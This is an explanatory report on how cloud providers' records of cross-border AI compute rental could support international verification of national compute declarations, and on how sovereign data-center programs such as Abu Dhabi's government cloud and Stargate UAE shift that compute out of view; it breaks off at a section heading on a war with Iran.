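# Sovereign AI Compute and the Share of Computing Power Rented Across Borders

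## What cross-border compute rental is and what a provider's report would show

Cross-border compute rental is the renting of AI computing power when the data center, the company operating it, or both are based in a different country from the customer. The best-known sellers are American companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips are called neoclouds.

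Cloud companies keep records of the compute they rent out, and some proposals for international oversight of AI would use those records. The companies would file provider reports with a government or an inspecting body, stating which foreign customers rented how much compute. Inspectors could then compare these reports with a state declaration, which is a government's own statement of the AI compute it hosts or uses. Governments are also building data centers at home, passing data-localization laws that keep certain data in the country, and buying "sovereign" cloud services, over which a chosen country's law, staff or companies have a stated degree of control. If these trends move computing out of the foreign rental market, provider reports will no longer cover it. How much computing the reports could lose depends first on what a rental consists of and what the seller records.

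### From the chip to the bill

The customer rents time on accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs. One computer may hold several, and fast links join many computers into a cluster. The data center houses the cluster and supplies power, cooling and connectivity. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe facilities with tens of thousands of accelerators and say AI developers often rent because of the upfront cost.

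Computing power is usually rented as infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. Under the definition that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an IaaS customer can choose any software to run, including the operating system, while the provider maintains the machines. Some customers rent whole physical servers, and others rent part of a server shared with other tenants. A chatbot user also relies on a distant data center but can run only the software the chatbot company has installed, so using a chatbot doesn't count as IaaS.

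Buyers of thousands of accelerators usually negotiate with a sales team rather than order online, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). They have to ask in advance because the chips are scarce, and buyers want them in one connected cluster. The provider therefore learns the size of the job before it begins, and afterwards bills by the chip and the hour.

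Suppose a Brazilian firm rents 1,000 accelerators from a US cloud company for thirty days. That makes 720 hours per chip, or 720,000 accelerator-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the bill comes to about $2.2 million. The same invoice also puts a ceiling on the computing done. Take a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a round figure. The ceiling is then:

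1,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 720 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

The true figure will be lower, since real clusters idle and stall. Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate compute accounting, and its great convenience is that the provider needs no access to the customer's code. (US export rules rate chips on a related scale, total processing performance or TPP: trillions of operations per second times the bit length. The chip in the example scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000.)

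### Customer, site and operator

The Brazilian firm first rents the 1,000 accelerators in a US company's data center in Virginia. It then moves its work to the same company's data center in São Paulo, perhaps because a Brazilian client wants its data kept in the country. Brazil is now the host state, the country where the machines are located, but the operator is still American. Both arrangements count as cross-border rental, the first because the site and the operator are foreign to the customer, and the second because the operator is. If the firm had rented from a Brazilian operator in São Paulo instead, the rental would not have crossed a border and no foreign company would have a record of it.

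The company that signs a cloud contract can be in a different country from the chips. AWS assigns the signing company by the customer's account country, which normally follows the tax registration or billing address. Customers in Brazil have contracted with a local company, Amazon AWS Serviços Brasil Ltda., since November 2020, according to a copy of the AWS customer agreement. If the firm in the example used AWS, its contract would already be with the Brazilian company while the chips were in Virginia, and the move to São Paulo would not change that. A reporting rule therefore has to specify whether the signing company, its parent or the owner of the machines must report.

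### What the provider can and cannot put in a report

The table lists the fields a full provider report could contain. It draws mainly on Heim and colleagues' survey of providers' data and the customer checks Egan and Heim suggested.

| Field | Where the provider gets it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, contacts | Account opening | Customers can fake much of it |
| Owners and parent company | Company papers, if the provider asks | Shell companies |
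| Place from which the customer connects | IP addresses | Customers can disguise it |
| Data center where the chips stand | The provider's own operations | Few, if the operator reports honestly |
| Chip type, number and hours | Billing | Very hard for a customer to alter |
| Means of payment | Billing | The payer may not be the user |
| Final user behind a reseller | The reseller's files | Depends on the reseller |
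| Stated purpose | The customer's word | Hard to verify |

A provider can report more reliably on how its machines were used than on who used them. A US company could say with some confidence that an account used 720,000 accelerator-hours in São Paulo, but it would be less sure whose account it was. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 what data providers collect, commenters replied that there was no uniform set, though an email address and a payment method were normal. Their answers appear in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the customer-identification rule proposed by the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Providers probably scrutinize multimillion-dollar orders more closely, if only to make sure they get paid.

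Resale is the most serious problem for a provider's report. If the Brazilian firm divides its 1,000 accelerators among ten clients in three countries, the US company still has only one Brazilian customer on its books. Egan and Heim wanted providers to look into such sub-tenants "where relevant", which leaves much to judgment. A customer can also split an order among several providers. To reconstruct the full order, the providers would have to share customer information, which US antitrust law may restrict.

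Providers also can't normally see what a customer uses the compute for, since by design they don't inspect the customer's code or data. They can guess from outward signs such as power draw and network traffic. Heim and colleagues cite experiments in which software sorted AI jobs by model type with 95 percent accuracy, but they doubt it would be as accurate in a commercial data center. The experimenters had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when a mistake leads to a report to a regulator. For checking how much compute a country uses, this limitation matters less than resale, which can cause hours to be counted under the wrong country. An accelerator-hour counts the same whether it trained a model or answered users' questions.

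### The know-your-customer proposals of 2023 and 2024

Egan and Heim modeled their proposal on banking's "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify their clients and report suspicious activity. Their immediate worry was a gap in US export controls. The US had restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim proposed that US providers identify any customer above a compute threshold, keep records, and report those who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

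They suggested starting the threshold at roughly the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. The Brazilian firm's $2.2 million month falls far below that. The high threshold suited their aim of finding the few developers of potentially dangerous models without burdening everyone else. But it is a serious defect when tallying a whole country's compute, because the total includes ordinary rentals.

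Banking also shows how reporting rules can fail. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers also learned to split cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposed a wider scheme in 2024, in which providers would keep records, secure AI systems against theft, verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. In many cases, providers would hold the data and release it only in response to a legal demand. They would report automatically in cases such as a very large training run. An inspecting body would therefore have no running total of foreign rentals unless a separate law required one.

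Both papers acknowledged that oversight might drive customers away. Egan and Heim feared that a US scheme without foreign partners would push privacy-minded customers toward places with lighter rules, and Heim and colleagues thought it could hurt US providers' sales to foreign public bodies. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, similarly argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that even the appearance of US government interference could undermine trust in American clouds. None of the three estimated the loss, but if they were right, a reporting duty would reduce some of the rentals it was meant to count.

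### What the law requires today

The US government took up part of the idea. Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 had already told the Commerce Department to propose customer identification rules for IaaS, aimed at foreign hackers. Order 14110 of October 2023 added requirements for US providers to report when a foreign person uses their services to train a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and to make their foreign resellers identify customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a proposed rule covering both orders on January 29, 2024.

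The text in AGORA would require every US provider to collect a foreign customer's name, address, place of use, means of payment and IP addresses, along with the names of its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who control the customer or own at least 25 percent of it. "Place of use" means where the customer works, which may be far from the servers. Providers would not have to collect the chip type, number of chips, hours or data-center location. They would keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Each year they would send the department a certificate describing their identification program, with the number of customers and a list of foreign resellers. Even if the rule were in force, the provider would have the Brazilian firm's name on file but would not routinely report that the firm had used 720,000 accelerator-hours.

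The proposed duties have another gap for servers in São Paulo. The duties apply to US persons, a term that includes companies organized under US law and their foreign branches. The definition does not mention foreign subsidiaries, and commenters had argued in 2021 for leaving them out. If the US parent owns the São Paulo servers, the service still counts as a US product, and the Brazilian subsidiary that sells it might be subject to the duties for resellers. If the subsidiary owns the servers, the definitions do not seem to cover the rental. In Virginia, the service is a US product whoever owns the machines, because they operate on US territory.

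The proposed rule is not law. Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and in spring 2026 the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert still listed the rule as "processing consultation"; AGORA lists it as proposed and not enacted. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. A presidential notice of March 2026 in the Federal Register (2026) lists order 13984 among the steps taken under the continuing cyber emergency, and notes that a January 2025 order revoked order 14110. The department could therefore still finish the customer-identification part, but the order behind the report on foreign AI training and the explicit duty concerning resellers is no longer in force, although order 13984 does mention sub-lessees.

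A general provider report, covering who rented how much and where, remains a proposal, and the reports that the law already requires are narrower or concern something else. Since January 15, 2026, an exporter seeking case-by-case review of a license to ship chips of the Nvidia H200 class (below 21,000 TPP) to China or Macau must list certain remote users and certify that the buyer screens its own customers. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the listed users are those who are located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The list is drawn up before the chips ship, doesn't record hours rented, and would not include a Brazilian firm renting in São Paulo. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 also requires a report from exporters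 who use its exemption to send advanced chips to US-headquartered users in Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That report would cover the hardware but not the tenants. In the European Union, as Heim and colleagues note, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report their energy performance. This rule applies to domestic and foreign operators, but it covers electricity and equipment and doesn't require them to name customers.

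### Testing a state declaration

Suppose such reports did exist, and Brazil declared that organizations in the country used 5 million accelerator-hours last month. Inspectors would add up the hours that foreign providers had reported for Brazilian customers. A sum of 6 million would mean that the declaration was too low or that some provider had booked hours to the wrong country. A sum of 4 million would fit the declaration, but inspectors would have only Brazil's word for the remaining million. The reports can give a minimum for the true figure but not a maximum. Now suppose the Brazilian government bought 20,000 accelerators, put them in a state-owned building and had a public agency run them around the clock, adding 14.4 million accelerator-hours a month. No foreign company would be renting out this computing power, so the hours would not appear in any provider's report. The inspectors'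 sum would stay at 4 million whether Brazil declared the new site or hid it. Heim and colleagues would extend oversight to companies that use their own data centers, so that a technology firm could not escape by calling its computing internal. But a US law of that kind would bind only companies within US jurisdiction, so it would not cover a Brazilian agency running machines in Brazil.

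## Measuring the share by place, by operator and by what gets reported

If Brazil's declared 5 million accelerator-hours were accurate, the 4 million in foreign providers' reports would make up 80 percent of the country's use. Once the state-owned site added its 14.4 million hours, the same 4 million would make up only 21 percent, even though foreign companies had lost no customers. Cross-border rental would have shrunk as a share of the total but not in hours. The share also depends on whether one sorts the hours by where the machines are, who runs them, or whether anyone would report them.

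### Three shares of one total

Let D be the AI compute that a country's customers use in some period, in accelerator-hours or any other consistent unit. It has three parts:

D = O + L + A

- O is compute at home that domestic operators run, including machines that a ministry or company runs for itself.
- L is compute at home that foreign operators run.
- A is compute that customers rent abroad from foreign operators.

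The share by place is A/D, and it covers only computing that leaves the country. The share by operator is (L + A)/D, which covers everything a foreign company runs. The visible share is the part that would appear in provider reports:

(vL × L + vA × A) / D

Here vL and vA are the fractions of L and A that are reported. When the Brazilian firm moved its work from Virginia to the same US company's data center in São Paulo, its hours moved from A to L. That lowers Brazil's share by place but does not change its share by operator. The visible share changes only if vL and vA differ, which they may well do because the proposed US rule does not clearly cover servers that a foreign subsidiary owns. Reporting thresholds and resale can lower both fractions. If only US companies had to report, hours on a Chinese company's servers in São Paulo would count toward L but appear in no report.

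*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) similarly separates place from nationality across the whole AI supply chain. It links Switzerland to nine positions in the chain through companies based there and to one through activity on Swiss territory. Vietnam is linked to one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link is enough to establish that a government has control.

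The formulas simplify in two ways. First, D counts use, so a US company's São Paulo servers belong in Brazil's L only for the hours that Brazilian customers rent. Hours that a Chilean firm rents there go into Chile's A. Second, the formulas omit a domestic operator's machines abroad, such as a Brazilian cloud company's servers in Miami rented to a Brazilian client. That is cross-border rental by site, but no foreign company would have a record of the tenant's name. The amount is probably small for most countries. China is the likely exception because its large cloud companies have data centers abroad.

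### A country whose use triples

Take an invented country whose AI compute use grows from 100 units to 300. All three parts grow, at very different rates.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| O: at home, domestic operators | 20 | 90 |
| L: at home, foreign operators | 30 | 150 |
| A: abroad, foreign operators | 50 | 60 |
| D: total | 100 | 300 |
| Share by place | 50% | 20% |
| Share by operator | 80% | 70% |
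| Visible share if vL = 1 and vA = 1 | 80% | 70% |
| Visible share if vL = 0.5 and vA = 1 | 65% | 45% |

Tripling is fast but plausible. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that the world's capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country whose use grew at that pace would triple it in eleven months.

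Foreign companies still run 210 of the country's 300 units of computing. Their business inside the country grew fivefold, and rental abroad grew by 20 percent. Yet a newspaper could truthfully report that foreign data centers' share of the country's computing had collapsed from half to a fifth.

A fall in vL, the fraction of local foreign-run hours that reach a report, is the bigger danger to the provider reports. Suppose every foreign-run hour is reported at the start, but later only half of the local ones are, perhaps because local subsidiaries now own the machines. The visible share then falls from 80 percent to 45. Of those 35 points, 10 come from the growth of domestic operators and 25 from the reporting gap. A given fall in vL lowers the visible share more when L/D is higher. Losing half of the local reports would have lowered it by 15 points when L/D was 30 percent, but lowers it by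 25 now that L/D is 50 percent. A country that persuades foreign companies to build locally therefore makes the visible share more sensitive to the wording of the reporting rule, even if no customer changes supplier.

In absolute terms the reports still grow, from 80 units to 135. The unreported part grows from 20 to 165.

### Who runs data centers outside the United States

No government publishes O, L and A. The nearest thing to evidence on the balance between O and L is a dataset in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* by Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026). They wanted to know how often a foreign government might have a legal claim on a data center because of the nationality of the company running it. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they searched 193 countries, starting each search by asking the AI search tool Perplexity a standard question about "sovereign compute projects".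 Reviewing the results by hand left them with 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Few projects published their chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a proxy for capacity.

US companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of the value. Among projects with reported AI uses, they operated 27 percent of the projects and 56 percent of the value. The preprint of *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) has an appendix with the full breakdown, rounded to the nearest percent:

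| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, inside and outside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues put the foreign-operated share at about 53 percent of value, the sum of the US and Chinese figures. But most of the Chinese value is in China, where those companies are domestic, and their operations outside China account for 1 percent. Counting their value in China as domestic makes the foreign share about 49 percent and the domestic share about 15 percent.

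The operator is unidentified for 36 percent of the value outside the US. If all of that share were domestic, foreign companies would run 49 percent of the value, and if all of it were foreign, they would run 85 percent. For AI projects, the range is 56 to 81 percent. The corresponding figure in the invented country, L/(O + L), rises from 60 to 62.5 percent. The real data are too imprecise to detect a change of that size, or one ten times larger.

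The unknown operators may not resemble the known ones, so assuming that they do is not a safe way to narrow the range. Where the researchers could identify an operator, US companies had about 75 percent of the value, and the researchers suggest their estimate may understate the US role in existing data centers. But they began with a list of well-known companies to label as operators by default, subject to a manual check. The list had ten US companies, twelve Chinese ones and four from other countries. A local operator that few people abroad have heard of seems more likely to end up among the unidentified.

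The dataset also defines "operator" too loosely for a reporting scheme. The term covers any company that ran a data center's operations or provided cloud services in it. One of the ten US operators is Equinix, whose main business is leasing space and power to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix knows who its tenants are but would not normally have a record of their accelerator-hours.

The amount of money is also an imperfect measure, because land, labor and imported equipment cost different amounts in different countries, and some of the projects may never be finished. About 12 percent of the projects had reported setbacks such as delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers. The rate was 25 percent in France and 30 percent in Malaysia.

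The regional pattern is more informative than the global average. US companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. Only five countries had a mix. Reports from US companies would therefore cover some countries fairly well but be nearly useless for others, such as Ghana and Zambia, where Chinese operators had a strong presence. More than $10 billion in projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had no identifiable US or Chinese operator.

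### What a count of cloud regions adds

Richardson and colleagues relied on announcements by companies and governments. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) instead used the cloud companies' own lists of "regions", clusters of linked data centers from which customers choose where to run their work. It covered AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as of October 2023 and found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent Nvidia GPUs in 101 of these regions, in 30 countries. Of the 101 regions, 27 were in China, 22 in the US and 52 elsewhere.

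Chip quality varied more than the number of regions. Nine regions offered the H100, the most powerful chip in the census, with eight in the US and one in the Netherlands. Only one of Brazil's five regions had GPUs, and these were V100s, a model from 2017. A Brazilian firm that wanted H100s from one of the six companies had to rent them abroad.

This makes any later fall in the share by place harder to interpret. One expert told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that nearly all new GPUs probably went to North American regions first and reached Europe afterwards. If the newer chips later arrive in São Paulo, hours that Brazilian customers used to rent in Virginia can move to L without any new law or government project. Part of a decline in A/D could therefore come from the ordinary spread of hardware, and one would need to subtract that part before attributing the rest to sovereignty policy.

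The census counts a region with a few dozen GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands, a serious weakness that the researchers acknowledge. None of the ten experts they interviewed could or would give quantities. The census also leaves out custom chips such as Google's TPUs, for practical reasons.

A later Oxford paper, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, uses the same method and covers nine cloud companies with roughly 70 percent of the global market. It divides compute sovereignty into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centers' owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the paper counted 225 regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators, in 33 countries. Of those countries, 24 had hardware for training AI.

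The territory level roughly corresponds to O + L, and the nationality of the data-center owners helps separate L from O. The chip supplier matters for export controls, but an operator can report hours on a Huawei chip as easily as on an Nvidia one. None of the three levels captures A, because a list of what a country hosts doesn't include what its companies rent elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues' dataset has the same gap.

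### Why the US share ranges from 22 to 76 percent

One could also try to estimate A from the share of the world's computing that is in the US or belongs to US companies. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, tracks the data centers of 21 large cloud and internet companies and reported in *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025) that 55 percent of their capacity was in the US. Epoch AI tracks chips through customs records and domestic production figures. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

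| Source | What it counts | Assigned to the US by | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues | Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | Site | 22% |
| Synergy Research Group | Hyperscale data-center capacity, third quarter of 2025 | Site | 55% |
| Epoch AI | AI compute since 2022 | Site | 72% |
| Epoch AI | AI compute, end of 2025 | Owner (five companies) | 71% |
| Richardson and colleagues | Estimated world compute capacity | Site or operator | 76% |

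The 22 percent is the 22 US regions out of 101, with every region counted equally. Synergy's 55 percent covers all kinds of computing, so it includes data centers that handle email and video as well as those full of GPUs. It also covers only the large operators, which had 48 percent of all data-center capacity at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity*. Epoch AI counts only AI chips, which are more concentrated in the US than data centers in general.

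Epoch AI's figures of 71 and 72 percent describe different sets of chips. The ownership figure includes chips that the five companies keep in other countries and leaves out chips that other firms own in the US. The owner is also not always the company that would file the report. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out again to its own customers. An inspector who added up both companies' reports could count the same accelerator-hour twice, because the neocloud would list Microsoft as the customer and Microsoft would list the final tenant.

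Planned projects also complicate the comparison. Richardson and colleagues mix them with existing ones, while a Federal Reserve (2026) note plots existing and planned AI clusters separately. The note treats its figures for China as lower bounds and leaves China out of the planned clusters for lack of information. Synergy says in *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) that almost half of the nearly 1,500 large data centers in the pipeline are in the US. That is a share of facilities, so it can't be compared directly with the 55 percent of existing capacity.

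The 76 percent comes from combining two of these measures. Richardson and colleagues took a Synergy estimate that 54 percent of the world's capacity was in the US and added the US-operated 48 percent of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

They call this a rough initial estimate of how much computing the US government might have some legal claim on. But the 54 percent, from Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*, covers hyperscale data centers, while the 48 percent covers a broader set of projects. For AI data centers, they kept the 54 percent, applied 56 percent to the remaining 46 percent, and got 80 percent. Replacing the 54 percent with Epoch AI's 72 percent would give about 88 percent, or 82 percent if US companies operate none of the computing in China. Both results still mix datasets, so they are less precise than they look.

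Secondary sources often don't distinguish where compute is located from who owns it. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for an estimate that the US "controls" about 75 percent of frontier AI compute, against 15 percent for China, but "controls" could refer to either location or ownership. Customs records can also mislead, because chips don't always stay in the country listed as their destination. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute.

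A cannot be calculated from the US share alone, even if that share is known exactly, because most of the computing in the US may be for American users. Suppose 72 of every 100 units are in the US, as published, and the other 28 serve only customers outside it. If those customers also rent 12 of the American units, their share by place is 12/40, or 30 percent. If they rent only 2, it is 2/30, or 7 percent.

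Ownership figures also don't show how much computing power is rented. The hyperscalers rent out some of their chips, use some for their own AI labs and run their own products on others. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which use is largest. The chips Google uses to train its own models, for example, belong to a cloud company, but no customer has rented them.

### Whether any series shows a decline

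None of these series records the customer's country, so none can show whether A/D or the visible share has fallen. Most of them are evidence against the idea that computing is leaving the US or US companies. In the longest series on the US share, from Synergy Research Group, the US share of hyperscale capacity rose from 52 percent in the third quarter of 2022 to 55 percent in 2025. *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026) lists five places outside the US among the world's 20 largest hyperscale locations, down from six a year earlier and seven the year before that. Synergy expects the US to have well over half of the world's data-center capacity for the next five years. Epoch AI's ownership series covers only eight quarters but rises faster, from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

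The rise in US companies' ownership share is decent evidence against a big global shift to sovereign computing up to 2025. If sovereign projects had already moved a large part of the world's AI computing away from US companies, that share should have fallen or at least leveled off. The rise is much weaker evidence about any one country. Demand from American AI developers could account for all of it, and foreign customers might be bringing their work home at the same time with little effect on the global percentages.

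Synergy also has figures on machines that organizations keep on their own premises, which outside the US would mostly belong in O. The share of the world's data-center capacity in these machines fell from 56 percent in 2018 to 32 percent at the end of 2025, and Synergy forecasts 19 percent by 2031. If organizations were leaving the cloud for their own machines, one would expect this share to rise. The figures cover all computing, though, and Synergy says that AI has recently given on-premise capacity "something of a boost".

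In the two Oxford counts, researchers found accelerators in 101 regions and then in 132. The second count covered nine cloud companies instead of six, so some of the additional regions may already have existed at the time of the first.

Richardson and colleagues' data ends in the third quarter of 2024, before many of the recent national programs. They recorded the year of each announcement, so one could sort the operators by year and look for a trend. But planned data centers often have no publicly named operator yet, and the newest projects would be the most likely to lack one. The US share could therefore appear to fall only because those operators are missing from the data.

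## National data-center programs, what they add and who runs them

The Sovereign AI Index, a list of national AI projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is more recent than Richardson and colleagues' data. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the index gained 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Half of the projects on the list date from those twelve months.

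A national data center takes computing out of the provider reports only if a domestic organization runs it. Some of the best-known "sovereign" sites have American operators, and others have no working chips yet.

### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The main page of CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 185 projects as of June 2026, though the article on the second wave gives 184. CNAS defines a sovereign AI project as a government-backed AI initiative that is explicitly tied to national strategic interests and has material public investment in domestic compute, models or data. About 109 of the projects, or 59 percent, are infrastructure, such as data centers, supercomputers and programs that give users access to chips. Among new projects in the first half of 2026, the share was 80 percent.

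The methodology memo for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes the US and China. For infrastructure projects, the chips must be in the country or, for joint programs such as the EU's, in the region. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million. A foreign vendor can run the machines as long as a ministry, state fund or state-owned company is a party to the contract or helps pay for it. A sovereign project can therefore add to L, the foreign-run computing at home, as easily as to O, the domestic-run part.

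The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the investment that governments and companies have disclosed, and the top ten countries for about 90 percent. But CNAS warns that these totals combine announced roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish them.

A program's budget can be a poor guide to how much computing power it adds. The index gives Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud a budget of $3.54 billion and "more than 4,000" Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, or about $885,000 per GPU. That is more than ten times the cost per chip of a large AI data center, including the building. The budget matches the 13 billion dirhams that Abu Dhabi announced in January 2025 for its entire government digital strategy through 2027, so most of it probably pays for things other than GPUs.

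More than three-fifths of the tracked projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have an American partner. But CNAS counts as a partner any company whose technology a project depends on, including one that only sold it chips. The French system Adastra2 has two American partners, AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied its 112 accelerators and the surrounding machine. A French public computing center runs it, and a French allocation process determines who may use it. Poland's Helios, with 464 accelerators, has three American suppliers but is run by a Polish university, and neither project would give an American company a list of users.

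The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the April and August 2026 releases. The rise may partly reflect a move away from American companies, but it may also reflect how many of the projects are new. The first release covered 139 projects, as a co-author of the index noted in consensusdrift's post in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, so about a quarter of the current list is recent. New projects often haven't chosen a supplier. Spain's 1HealthAI, a planned $97 million supercomputing project, has only Spanish and EU partners listed, and its accelerators are "Not specified". When it buys chips, it will quite possibly gain an American partner without any change in who runs the site.

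The number of projects is also a poor measure of accelerator-hours, because Adastra2, with 112 chips, counts the same as a campus designed for hundreds of thousands.

### Abu Dhabi's government cloud

Oracle, the American software and cloud company, runs the Abu Dhabi cloud. The emirate's Department of Government Enablement sponsors it, and Core42, part of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, provides the infrastructure. CNAS lists it as operational, which under the index's definitions means that services are at least partly available. Oracle (2025) said in November 2025 that the cluster "will be powered by" more than 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, but neither source confirms that all of them are running.

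The intended users are government bodies and companies in fields such as energy, finance, health care and telecoms, which have to follow rules on where their data is kept. Oracle, as the cloud operator, would presumably have their accounts and usage records. In a provider report, this sovereign cloud would look much like an ordinary Oracle region in Abu Dhabi. The main uncertainty is how finely the records separate the users. If the government department is Oracle's only customer for a reserved part of the cloud, Oracle might report dozens of agencies as one large tenant. This wouldn't affect a national total, since all the hours would still count under the UAE.

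### Stargate UAE

The other Abu Dhabi project is far larger. In May 2025 the US and UAE governments announced a campus with 5 gigawatts of power for AI data centers. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents it as the first partnership in a program to help governments build "sovereign AI capability". Yet *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), on the UAE president's official website, says that G42 will build the cluster and two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate it.

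The permitted users are also largely American. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus's compute as reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with rules for checking their customers. Those companies are supposed to serve a region extending up to 3,200 kilometers from the UAE, where nearly half the world's population lives. So most of the site's computing may never count toward the UAE's total. Hours that an Indian company rents there from an American cloud provider count as India's compute abroad, and hours that OpenAI uses to train a model there belong to an American customer. Counting the whole campus as Emirati use would overestimate the UAE's compute many times over.

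Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 23, 2026, estimates the site's current capacity at zero and expects the first 200 megawatts on December 1. Those 200 megawatts would provide about 253,000 H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed, and the full gigawatt would provide about 2 million in early 2028. Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished, so it inferred the rest from company statements and the progress of a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate.

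The UAE's ambassador to Washington announced in May 2026 that the first batch of Nvidia chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The ambassador did not say how many chips there were or which site would get them.

The export licenses give an idea of who will own the hardware. The first ones covered chips for American operators in the UAE and none for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, which cites Bloomberg. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft alone had permission to send more than 60,000 Nvidia chips. In November 2025, the US allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100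 at the 8-bit operations Epoch AI uses for its conversion, so 35,000 of them equal about 88,000 H100s, enough to fill about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI thinks further agreements may let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 top chips a year.

The US may be able to monitor even the chips that G42 owns and uses itself. Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reports that the approval was contingent on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress that G42 had agreed to a "common operating picture" that would let American policymakers see whether anyone was improperly using its clusters. It is unusual for a domestic operator to give a foreign government access to information about use, and G42 agreed because it needed American chips. Helberg described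 the arrangement as a way to detect improper access, and it wouldn't necessarily record hours by customer. The US would also have no obligation to share the information with an international inspector.

### The war with Iran

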